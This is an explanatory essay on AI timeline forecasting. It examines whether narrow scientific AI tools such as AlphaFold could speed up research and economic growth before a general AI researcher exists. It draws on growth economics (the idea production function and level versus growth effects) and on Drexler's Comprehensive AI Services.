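# How timeline forecasts change if narrow AI tools alone can transform the pace of science

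## What the forecasts predict and how research drives growth

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, usually one the forecaster expects to be historically important. Forecasters' methods range from surveys of researchers to elaborate models of computing power. Most forecasters, though, assume that science will speed up sharply once AI can do a human scientist's whole job, because computers can then run millions of copies of it. On that assumption, the key date is the arrival of a general AI researcher, meaning a system that can do every cognitive part of a researcher's job across fields.

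Some AI systems already do one bounded piece of research very well, though they do not choose their own problems or carry a project through. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, as a specialised model that automates part of the research process. Hundreds of such tools, directed by scientists, might together transform science years before anyone builds a general AI researcher. Forecasts based on when the general system will arrive would then give dates that are too late. Alternatively, the work that the tools cannot do might still hold scientists back. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing exactly what the forecasters are predicting and how economists think research leads to growth.

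### Abilities and effects

Some forecast milestones are abilities. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Expert surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Other milestones are effects on the world, regardless of the system's abilities, and these are usually called "transformative AI". The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, makes the same distinction in its reference entry *Transformative AI*, which treats superintelligence, like AGI, as a term for capabilities.

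*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that terms defining AI by its abilities, such as AGI, imply that human-like or very general systems deserve most of the concern. A forecaster who asks only when AGI will arrive leaves out any transformation caused by AI that falls short of it.

The possibility that narrow tools alone could transform science also affects how one reads a forecast date. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed a survey that asked leading AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. Karnofsky had strong reservations about such surveys because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He also considered high-level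 machine intelligence mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI. If he is right, a forecast for high-level machine intelligence is at best a late estimate for transformative AI, and narrow tools would make a difference only if they transformed science before high-level machine intelligence arrived.

### Karnofsky's definitions

Most later writers quote the same essay's definition of transformative AI, which is roughly AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on historical impact and sets no conditions on how the AI works, how general it is or how much human help it needs.

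Karnofsky found that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition with three descriptions, any one of which is enough. The first is AI that can do, unaided and at comparable cost, the tasks involved in most of the world's full-time jobs, or in jobs that pay more than half of the world's wages. Another is AI technologies, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that become the main driver of a transition on that scale. The description that covers science is the strictest about the division of labour, because the AI must be able to fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, "unaided by humans", in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. He said this condition was meant to distinguish these systems clearly from the AI of 2016. It concerns what the AI could do alone, and he expected that in practice human scientists might well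 work with it and achieve more.

Suppose biologists using a hundred narrow tools produce, within a decade or two, advances that historians later rank with the steam engine. The tools would be transformative AI by the impact definition. They would probably not be by the detailed definition, since humans picked the problems, joined the steps and decided what to believe, and since the tools are neither a general replacement for paid work nor a surveillance system. Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, and one of his examples of transformative AI is a system that speeds up particular, highly important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. The detailed definition also allows a system to be limited to one field. A system that could do all of the research in battery chemistry, and nothing else, would qualify if the batteries changed the world enough. But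 a narrow tool performs only some of a scientist's functions, so the detailed definition excludes it.

Karnofsky's later essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, meaning AI that can take over essentially everything people now do to make science and technology advance faster. He chose the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI. PASTA need not be a single system. He imagines separate AIs that write papers, criticise blueprints or judge whether an idea is original, with "manager" AIs allocating the work. He expects a gradual start, in which many different systems, each with its own market, complement human researchers in more and more tasks.

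Narrow tools therefore appear in the PASTA story as a stage on the way. Progress becomes explosive only when some set of systems covers everything that formerly required a human, because new ideas would then let PASTA systems make more and better PASTA systems, which would have more ideas. Today's AI contributes to innovation but leaves humans as the bottleneck, and the number of humans grows slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones reaches a similar position from growth theory. He observes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and he concludes that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of such "weak links". Anyone who thinks that narrow tools could be enough has to explain why less automation than this would suffice.

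### What counts as transformative

An effect milestone must specify how large the effect is. Open Philanthropy published a separate note to stress that it meant an extremely large effect, larger than what people usually mean by a "transformative technology" or a fourth industrial revolution. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, counts AI as transformative when it raises the rate of progress tenfold. He bases this threshold on the industrial revolution, which raised the growth rate to roughly 10 to 20 times what it had been before 1700, so a tenfold increase is at the low end of that range.

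Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. If it grew by 20% a year, it would double in less than four years.

Benjamin Jones's model, however, applies to any measurable outcome, not just the growth of the whole economy. The outcome could be survival with a particular heart condition, a single firm's productivity, or a country's output per worker. People arguing for the tool-driven route can easily confuse a tenfold acceleration in one field with a tenfold acceleration in the economy, which is a very different claim.

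Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated what would happen if deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold and most other recent AI, spread through all American research and development. They measured how results in two computer-vision tasks depended on computing power and skilled people, and found that this research relied on capital far more than ordinary science does. Capital can grow faster than the supply of scientists, so research of this kind grows faster. In their model, productivity growth rises to between 1.7 and 2 times its average over the past 70 years. That increase would be very large by ordinary economic standards, but it is far short of tenfold, even though they generously assume that the rest of science can come to resemble computer vision.

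### The idea production function

Behind all of these numbers is an equation that economists call the idea production function. It relates the new knowledge that a society produces in a year to the research effort it puts in and the knowledge it already has. In its simplest form:

new ideas per year = productivity term × research effort × (existing knowledge)^φ

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) explains that if φ is above zero, past discoveries make researchers more productive, as when a microscope opens up a new class of questions. If φ is below zero, past discoveries make new ones harder, because people have already made the easy ones.

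What matters for growth is whether φ is below 1. Growth is a proportion: new knowledge divided by existing knowledge. Dividing both sides of the equation by existing knowledge gives

growth rate = productivity term × research effort × (existing knowledge)^(φ − 1)

When φ is below 1, the last exponent is negative, so growth from a constant research effort slows as knowledge accumulates. This happens even if each researcher finds more new ideas per year than before, because the stock of knowledge can grow proportionally faster than each researcher's output.

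Suppose the stock of knowledge stands at 100 units and researchers add 2 units a year, which is 2% growth. Later the stock doubles to 200, while the number of researchers and the productivity term stay the same.

| φ | New units per year at a stock of 200 | Growth rate | Research effort needed to keep growth at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 1.7% | 1.15 times |
| 0 | 2 | 1% | 2 times |
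| −2 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 8 times |

Two of these rows correspond to measurements. Charles Jones reports a φ of about 0.8 for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, and about −2 for the US economy as a whole. The implied values for corn and soybean yields are lower still, around −5 or −6.

The data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole US economy, the paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers. That number rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore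 dropped by a factor of 41, halving every 13 or 14 years. In the chip industry, achieving the same doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity has fallen across the economy as a whole. They report this economy-wide figure because research productivity could fall within every single technology while the economy avoided the decline by moving to new ones, as from steam to electricity to semiconductors. If new product lines had made up for the exhaustion of old ones, aggregate research productivity would have held steady.

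The evidence that φ is below 1 is stronger than the evidence for any exact value. The figure of −2 assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, research effort has its own exponent, usually written λ (lambda), which is less than 1. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data determine only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, which is about one third, and not the size of either quantity. If duplication is heavy, λ is small, and the same data are consistent with a φ near zero.

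AI can enter the equation in two places. General AI researchers add to research effort, as extra scientists would. A narrow tool instead raises the productivity term, because each scientist gets more done. In the simple version, a tenfold rise in either term multiplies growth by ten at first, so general AI has no advantage over narrow tools in the equation. But if φ is below 1, both gains shrink as knowledge accumulates, which is why Benjamin Jones expects a surge in AI capability to increase growth more at the beginning than later.

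### Explosive growth and computing power

With φ below 1, steady growth needs an ever larger research effort, and so far that effort has come from people. In Charles Jones's model, the long-run growth rate is therefore proportional to the rate of population growth. Forecasters who expect much faster growth think machines could replace scientists. A richer economy could then buy more of these machines, which would produce more ideas and make the economy richer still.

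If this loop is strong enough, growth becomes explosive. The growth rate, which is constant under ordinary exponential growth, instead keeps rising, so fast that the equations give an infinite income at a finite date. For example, an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size and starts at 2% a year doubles after 25 years, again after 12.5 more, and again after another 6.25, with infinitely many doublings within 50 years. Real economies would reach some physical limit first, so the infinity is best read as a sign that the model is being used outside the range where it should be trusted.

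A growth explosion is a stronger claim than a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines do all the work of production but land stays fixed, and its growth rate can rise by more than a factor of ten and then stay there. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, an explosion takes decades even in the most favourable case, and it occurs only once machines have taken over the last tasks that held output back. The feedback loop must also outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With the economy-wide ratio of one third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automated research on its own would not sustain even exponential growth in a constant population, though it could still bring a period of rapid growth while investment poured into research.

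Many timeline forecasts use compute-centric models, which derive AI capability mainly from the amount of computation available for training and running AI. These forecasts are based on projections of chips, spending and software efficiency. They typically place the milestone at the point when available computation passes an estimate of what a system with human-level abilities would need.

Trammell and Korinek illustrate this reasoning with a calculation that they do not intend as a forecast. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's stock of AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Because the calculation assumes software that matches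 the brain, a tool that does a fifth of a scientist's job very well adds no virtual researchers to the count, however much it speeds up the human ones.

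## What counts as a narrow tool, and the argument that tools could be enough

How much specialised tools could add to human scientists' work depends partly on which systems count as tools. A system can be narrow in the job it does, the field it works in or the amount it knows, and it can be narrow in one of these ways but broad in another. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of machine translation, which is a bounded job that a system would do better if it also knew some psychology, history and chemistry.

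### Three tests

For timeline forecasts, the job a tool does matters more than the knowledge built into it, because the job determines how much work is left for people. A tool counts as narrow only if its task is bounded, people choose the problem, and people judge the result of each step and decide what to do next. A task is bounded if people can say in advance what goes in, what comes out and what would make the output good.

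A system that fails one of these tests is not a narrow tool, but it need not be a general AI researcher either. Many systems scientists now use fall in between. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sorts them into specialised systems, assistants, agents and hybrid systems that also run physical experiments, and warns that the categories overlap.

| System | One bounded task? | People choose the problem? | People join the steps? | Narrow tool? |
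|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Biological foundation model | only once adapted | yes | yes | disputed |
| Language model in a search loop | yes | yes | yes, outside the loop | yes, with some dispute |
| Robot laboratory that plans its own experiments | no | yes | no | disputed |
| Research agent | no | usually | no | no |

AlphaFold clearly counts as a narrow tool. It takes a protein's sequence and predicts its shape. Malaria researchers, for instance, wanted the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito, but the leading laboratory methods had failed to reveal it. They obtained it by combining experiments with an AlphaFold prediction. People had picked the protein, knew why it mattered for a vaccine and fitted the prediction to their laboratory results.

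A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A biological one might be trained on DNA or protein sequences and then help with anything from judging the effect of a mutation to designing a new protein. In chemistry, SMI-TED was trained on 91 million molecular sequences and can be used to predict molecular properties and estimate reaction outcomes. It seems reasonable to count each adapted version of a foundation model as a narrow tool, because each has a single task and people use the versions one at a time for jobs they have chosen. Someone who counts the underlying model instead will say that it is already fairly general.

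A similar disagreement arises over language models in automated search loops. FunSearch pairs a language model, which writes candidate programs, with an evaluator that scores them and filters out errors and fabrications. It found new solutions to a problem in combinatorics, and Google's AlphaEvolve uses a similar evolutionary search to look for better algorithms. The loop joins some steps, but only as any optimisation program does when it tries a value, checks the result and tries another. People still choose the problem and specify what counts as a good solution, so the system is a narrow tool even though its main component is a general language model.

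A robot laboratory that only carries out a protocol written by a chemist is a narrow tool. ChemAgents, which combines a language model with laboratory robots, is more than that because it can also review the literature, design the experiments, analyse the data and refine the next round. In a search for catalysts containing five metals, chemists set the goal, but the system moved from one step to the next itself. It analysed data from 100 automated experiments and then optimised the most suitable composition.

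Research agents fit the definition of a narrow tool less well. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and protocols while scientists guide and assess it, and Sakana's AI Scientist can generate its own ideas, test them in computational experiments and write the manuscript. But agents may choose problems poorly. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that agents' ideas were more concentrated than human research and stayed closer to the literature they started from, even when the instructions asked for novel or high-impact ideas. They also matched later research frontiers less well. People who use these agents therefore still have good reason to pick the problems themselves.

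The hardest cases to classify are agents that stay within one field but do many of its steps. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes ChemCrow in chemistry and CRISPR-GPT in gene editing as domain-specific agents, and attributes the strong performance of such systems to planning and tool use that fit a narrow workflow. These agents are not narrow by the tests above, because the system joins the steps, though many researchers would call them narrow. The earlier example of a system that does all battery research is not narrow for the same reason.

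Counting these agents as tools would make the tool-driven route much easier to defend, since an agent that could run the whole of drug discovery would plainly speed it up. But the only difference between a tool and a general AI researcher would then be the number of fields each covers, and the general system might follow soon afterwards. If it did, a forecaster who treated its arrival as the start of faster science would be only slightly late.

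### The argument in five premises

The claim that narrow tools could transform the economy before a general AI researcher exists needs five premises:

1. Tools reach far beyond human performance on some research tasks.
2. Developers can cover enough tasks, in enough fields, with such tools.
3. Gains on the covered tasks raise the pace of whole research processes.
4. Gains across fields add up to an acceleration of the whole economy.
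5. All of this happens before a general AI researcher arrives.

If someone gives each premise a four-in-five chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in three. The claim that tools will transform just one field, such as materials science, is easier to defend because it requires neither the premise about the economy nor tools in every field.

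Superhuman performance is the easiest premise to check because the tasks are bounded. Researchers can compare a tool's output with known answers it has not seen, or time it against experts. Jedlička writes that AlphaFold reduced work that took months or years to minutes. He also cites Robin, an agent system for biomedical research, whose developers report that it analysed hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 294 hours for humans. That is nearly 600 times faster, but the comparison doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

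Showing that tools can cover enough tasks requires listing what researchers do and estimating, for each task, whether developers have data to train on and a way to check the output. Published successes are a biased sample because developers begin with the tasks that suit their methods. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can discover new scientific insights, observes that agents are especially effective when the objective is explicit and people can verify the outcome. It adds that a correct solution does not always bring understanding and might even hinder it. If other scientists need that understanding to open new lines of research, then finding it is another task on the list that current tools may not cover.

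Results on single tasks cannot show whether research as a whole gets faster. If a step takes up a tenth of a project's time, a tool that does it instantly shortens the project by only a tenth. The relevant evidence is the time and cost of entire projects, from question to usable result, preferably compared between similar teams with and without the tools.

To estimate the effect on the economy, economists need to know how much of total output depends on the fields that have sped up, and how large the spillovers are, meaning how much progress in one field makes research in another more productive. Without large spillovers, a handful of small fields could speed up tenfold while national income per person kept growing at its usual rate.

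The premise about timing compares two uncertain dates, when narrow tools transform the economy and when a general AI researcher arrives. Building the tools first isn't enough, because scientists have to adopt them, discoveries have to become products and the products have to spread. If all that takes fifteen years and a general AI researcher arrives in ten, the tools will not have transformed the economy before it arrives. Evidence on timing therefore includes the speed of adoption as well as forecasts for general systems. The two dates could be far apart if developers can make good tools without first making more general AI.

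### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler gave the fullest account of a world of specialised AI systems. He suggested thinking of advanced AI as services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client, rather than as the commonly imagined single agent that improves itself until it outperforms people at everything. He called the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

He starts with AI research, which consists of loosely connected tasks such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. If advances in AI can gradually speed up any human task, they can also speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. Better tools then lead to faster research, which leads to better tools. This loop works even though no individual system rewrites its own code,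 because the improvement takes place across the whole network of tools and developers.

In this way, the development of services can accelerate. Drexler expected AI progress per unit of human effort, a form of research productivity, to rise "without obvious bound" as automation approaches completeness. But he thought fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time. When he was writing, automated search could already discover better network designs, but only after people had defined what to search through. Even so, he argued that fairly narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas, and that anyone who looked only at the distant prospect of full automation would overlook this. His account of the intermediate period is close to the tool-driven route, applied to AI research.

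Drexler also separated the development of a service from its use. A translation system does not need to build other AI systems, just as a car does not need to contain a car factory. Developers can use far more computation to make a service than it needs to run, and they can draw on experience from every copy in use to improve the next version. So a system can be very good at its task without being able to learn new ones.

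To explain how narrow services could add up to broad ability, he pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Similar tasks lie near one another, so software can send a request to the closest tile. If the request falls into a gap, a service that builds other services makes a new tile, which is slower and takes more resources. Human organisations work a little like this. Hardly anyone has mastered organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but a chemical company can employ specialists in all four and do things that none of them could do alone.

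The picture strongly supports the idea that developers could cover many tasks without building one system that does them all. It is less useful for judging whether partial coverage would be enough. Drexler says that once the tiles cover everything, the collection of services is itself general artificial intelligence and differs from the usual idea of AGI mainly in not being a single agent. By then the services include scientific inquiry and long-term planning, so together they can do what a general AI researcher does. The tool-driven route requires a transformation to happen earlier, while the tiling still has large gaps and people do the work that falls in them.

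His argument for the feedback loop is also qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the loop is strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The loop is probably strongest in AI research, where developers can test many ideas by running a program. Biologists would benefit from better AI services too, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### One general system as the cheaper base

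Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with part of this. He found it plausible that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data was plentiful without ever producing general reasoning. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. This only partly supports the tool-driven route, because services that can replace people in most such jobs already go well beyond narrow tools.

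Ngo mainly doubted whether people could divide complex work into separate services. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations, reading and general background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Even when work does have parts, people may not know the best way to divide it. Ngo pointed out that systems trained on a whole task were already beating systems whose parts and connections people had designed.

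Ngo also noticed that people use largely the same mental faculties for most of the things they do. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once, in a single system that could also pick up new tasks without retraining. Combining narrow modules to do something new would also take a broad understanding of the world. Human scientists supply that understanding in the tool-driven route, but he expected strong pressure to remove people wherever they no longer improved on the AI's decisions. The period when people direct the tools could therefore end quickly, even if it went well.

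Foundation models soon made the point about shared faculties more concrete. Suppose a developer wants to automate 50 research tasks. Training a separate model for each might cost $20 million per model, or $1 billion in total. A general model might cost $600 million to train and $1 million to adapt to each task, or $650 million in total. A fifty-first task would then cost $1 million instead of $20 million. These figures are invented, but a general model does save money whenever the tasks have enough in common.

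Building tools on a shared foundation model affects the timing of automation as well as its cost. When every task needs its own model, developers automate the most valuable tasks first, so there may be many years in which tools cover some of science and people do the rest. With a shared model, developers automate little until the model is good enough, and then they can cover many tasks quickly. Foundation models therefore make it more plausible that tools will cover enough of research, but less plausible that this will happen long before a general AI researcher arrives, because both depend on the same models.

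OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology now provided translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. He had also argued in 2019 that a unitary AGI would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now considered that argument significantly, though not decisively, weaker. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and he expected developers to build them.

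He kept the services model. Developers still adapt language models to particular jobs through further training and prompts that set the context, which makes the models cheaper, better and more reliable. In his words, "Generality facilitates specialization." If so, the world may still contain many specialised services, but most will descend from a few general models. The most striking example of the feedback loop he could offer in 2023 was the use of language models to help train other language models, partly by generating data for them. He noted that strongly recursive improvement in basic AI research had not yet happened.

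### The case for specialisation in 2026

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend specialisation more confidently in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. They argue that specialised systems do better wherever performance matters most, and they name scientific discovery and medicine as areas where developers should build the strongest ones they can.

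Part of their case rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. They infer that a system with limited energy and computation will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the theorem covers all possible problems, including a vast number that no scientist will ever meet. It leaves open whether the problems scientists do meet have enough in common for one system to handle them well.

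Their argument from "negative transfer" is more specific. When developers train one model on several tasks, the tasks can compete for the model's capacity or push its internal settings in conflicting directions, which makes it worse at some of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared training can also help if the tasks have a common structure. They also point out that some large general models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which they take as evidence that breadth depends on specialisation. But such a model is still one general system, so the example is weak evidence that separate tools will prevail.

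Their best example is AlphaFold, whose developers designed both the training and the architecture for one scientific task. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system built to fold both laundry and proteins could match AlphaFold on proteins, unless it contained something like a specialized protein model.

The obvious reply is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still benefit from being trained for proteins alone. The distinction seems right, and it explains how specialised tools could keep their lead even as the methods for making them become more general.

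Even if narrow tools are the best tools, they may not arrive early. Goldfeder and colleagues say that generality is not bad, and they want engineers to combine specialist systems into larger ones where necessary. They propose that the field aim for an AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. Such an AI would be an excellent way to produce narrow tools, but it would also be close to a general AI researcher if it could learn to choose problems and join steps together.

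Some results Jedlička surveys suggest that general models are already the starting point for strong specialist models. Researchers made Centaur, which predicts human behaviour in psychological experiments, by further training a general language model on data from more than 60,000 participants. It outperformed models that psychologists had built for particular domains. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a long-standing problem in combinatorial geometry, and professional mathematicians examined the solution. If other sciences follow this pattern, the best tools will mostly be adapted versions of general models. The time available for the tool-driven route will then depend on how long those general models remain poor at choosing problems and carrying projects through.

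## Whether tools raise research productivity once or keep raising it

However long people direct research, the effect of their tools on growth depends on whether and how the tools keep improving after the first successes. A tool might make researchers more productive once and then stop improving. Developers might instead keep releasing better tools, each adding to the gains from the one before. The tools might also help developers build the next ones, which could make improvement accelerate.

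Economists distinguish between level effects, which are lasting gains in the amount of knowledge or output, and growth effects, which are lasting gains in how fast that amount grows. If a worker's pay rises 2% a year, a single extra rise of 10% has a level effect. Increasing the yearly rises to 3% instead has a growth effect, and leads to higher pay than the single rise after about a decade.

### A single jump

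In the idea production function, the growth rate of knowledge equals the productivity term times research effort times existing knowledge to the power φ − 1. The product of the first two is the effective research input, and β (beta) stands for 1 − φ. Whenever knowledge grows by 1%, effective research input must grow by about β% to keep the growth rate constant.

Bloom and colleagues found that US research productivity fell by a little over 5% a year. If twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas (λ = 1), β is this rate divided by the growth rate of knowledge, or about 3.1. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek, who use the same evidence to put the ratio of λ to β at about one third.

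Suppose knowledge is growing by 1% a year, which means effective research input is growing by 3.1% a year. (All the rates here compound continuously.) Then a new tool doubles the productivity term overnight, and nothing else changes.

Growth doubles to 2% at once, because the stock of knowledge is still the same. But with knowledge growing by 2% a year, researchers would now need 6.2% more effective input each year to keep that pace, and they are still getting only 3.1%. The growth rate therefore starts to shrink by the difference, 3.1% a year, which takes it from 2% to about 1.94% after one year. As growth slows, the shortfall narrows, and it disappears when growth is back at 1%. The full path is

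growth after t years = 1% ÷ (1 − ½e^(−0.031t))

Half of the extra growth is gone after about 13 years, when e^(−0.031t) equals two thirds and the rate has fallen to 1.5%.

Once growth has returned to 1%, the productivity term is twice as high as it would have been without the tool, so knowledge to the power 3.1 must also be twice as high. Knowledge itself is then higher by a factor of 2^(1/3.1), or 1.25. This lasting gain of 25% is a level effect, equal to about 22 years of ordinary progress.

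| Years after the jump | Growth, productivity doubled | Extra knowledge | Growth, productivity up tenfold | Extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | none | 10% | none |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 2.9% | 48% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% | 1.7% | 77% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 1.2% | 96% |
| Eventually | 1% | 25% | 1% | 110% |

Growth fades faster after a bigger jump. If the tool raised the productivity term tenfold, growth would begin at 10% but fall to 5.5% within about three years, so the economy would exceed the threshold for transformative acceleration only briefly. It would still make nearly 50 years of ordinary progress in the first ten. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, and this result is close to the lower end of that range. He had much more general systems in mind. A tool that speeds up only part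 of a researcher's work is unlikely to produce so large a jump, but a level effect can be historically important if it is large and arrives quickly.

The gain never fades if φ is exactly 1. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, use this assumption in a model of AI as a tool that supports scientists' judgement. They treat scientific productivity as the product of productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing, so a tool that doubled productivity in design alone would permanently double the growth rate. In the example above, knowledge after 50 years would be 65% higher than without the tool, compared with 21% higher when β is 3.1.

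Agrawal and colleagues call a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% transformational, though it is well below the tenfold threshold. Their choice of φ is also hard to reconcile with the historical record. With φ at 1 and an unchanged productivity term, the 23-fold increase in American researchers since the 1930s should have raised growth 23-fold, but growth fell slightly.

### A continuing supply of better tools

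For growth to stay at 10% a year, effective research input has to grow 3.1 times as fast, or 31% a year, doubling every 2.2 years for as long as the fast growth lasts. If research effort keeps growing at 3.1% a year, tools have to supply the other 28 percentage points by doubling the productivity term every two and a half years.

If such a supply of tools began today, growth would pass 5% after about seven years and 9% after about fourteen. By then, the tools would have made research about fifty times as productive as it would have been without them. Another ten years of 10% growth would require a further 16-fold improvement. If developers then ran out of improvements, growth would fall almost as quickly as it does after a single tenfold jump.

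A long series of successful tools may not be a supply of this kind, because the gains have to multiply. Suppose research consists of 50 equal fields, and each year developers give two of them a tool that doubles productivity there. After 25 years of such breakthroughs, research as a whole would be only twice as productive. Growth would rise from 1% to about 1.5% and then drift back down. To keep growth high, developers would have to double productivity in the same fields repeatedly.

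AI tools will speed up growth only if they add more to research productivity, year after year, than earlier tools did. Scientists acquired computers, electron microscopes and DNA sequencers during the decades that Bloom and colleagues measured, and research productivity fell anyway. The estimate of β therefore already includes whatever those inventions contributed.

### Making research depend more on capital

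One possible source of continuing improvement is investment. A country can't quickly increase its number of scientists, but it can build computers as fast as it can pay for them. The model in which Besiroglu and colleagues find a near-doubling of productivity growth rests on this difference. They split research effort into capital and scientists:

new ideas per year = constant × (research capital)^c × (scientists)^s × (existing knowledge)^φ

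The exponent c measures how strongly research responds to capital. When deep learning raises c, firms invest more in computing, which makes scientists more productive. The resulting ideas raise output, and some of that output pays for more computing. In the long run,

growth of knowledge = population growth × (c + s) ÷ (1 − φ − c)

A one-off rise in c therefore has a growth effect, even though φ is below 1, while a one-off rise in the constant at the front has only a level effect. So tools that make research depend more on machines can raise the long-run growth rate, which an equally impressive one-time saving of labour cannot do.

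To estimate c, Besiroglu and colleagues collected the performance and approximate computation use of 151 deep-learning models, published between 2012 and 2021, that classify images or find objects in them. To measure each research team's strength, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to condense authors' track records into a single number that predicted citations and journal quality. They then compared models from the same year, whose creators could draw on the same published ideas, to estimate how much further teams with more computation or stronger researchers had advanced beyond the standard models of the time.

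In the combined data, 1% more computation was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human expertise with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. With these returns, a laboratory would spend roughly 34% to 37% of its budget on computing. Estimating the two tasks separately widens the range to 29% to 44%. In American science and engineering, capital's share of spending is mostly between 3% and 20%.

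To extend these results to all research, Besiroglu and colleagues set s at 0.4 and φ at 0.5. Productivity growth then rises to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021. The estimate is 1.6% to 1.8% based on image classification alone and 3.1% to 3.9% based on object detection alone.

Computer vision may be an unusually favourable case. Labelled images were plentiful, whereas determining the structure of a single protein can take a lot of money and work, and extra computation achieves less where data are scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues recognise this problem but expect firms to invest in data wherever the research is valuable enough. They also assume that capital can replace scientists fairly easily, which their data support for computer vision. But their estimates are for research on AI models, which is done almost entirely on computers, whereas chemists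 still have to make compounds even if they have excellent models.

The choice of φ also matters a lot. Bloom and colleagues' results, combined with exponents for capital and scientists that add up to about a half, imply a φ of around −0.5. With that value in the same formula, growth rises to only about 1.4 times its earlier rate.

Computation alone would not easily keep growth at 10% either. If every field responded to it as computer vision did, and β were 3.1, supplying the missing 28% a year would require doubling the computation used in research every four to five months. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind milestone AI models had been doubling roughly every six months. Research as a whole would have to exceed that pace indefinitely, which would soon become unaffordable unless the price of computation fell almost as fast.

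### Automating a share of the remaining tasks each year

Machines could also keep taking over tasks that people now do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2019 model how this can sustain growth, and Trammell and Korinek set out a version of it for the production of goods.

Production in this model requires many tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Machines can do some of the tasks, and people must do the rest. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining human tasks, so each of those gets more labour. As long as machines are plentiful, the human tasks limit output, so the extra labour raises it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate. Ordinary exponential growth may therefore be the result of continuing automation.

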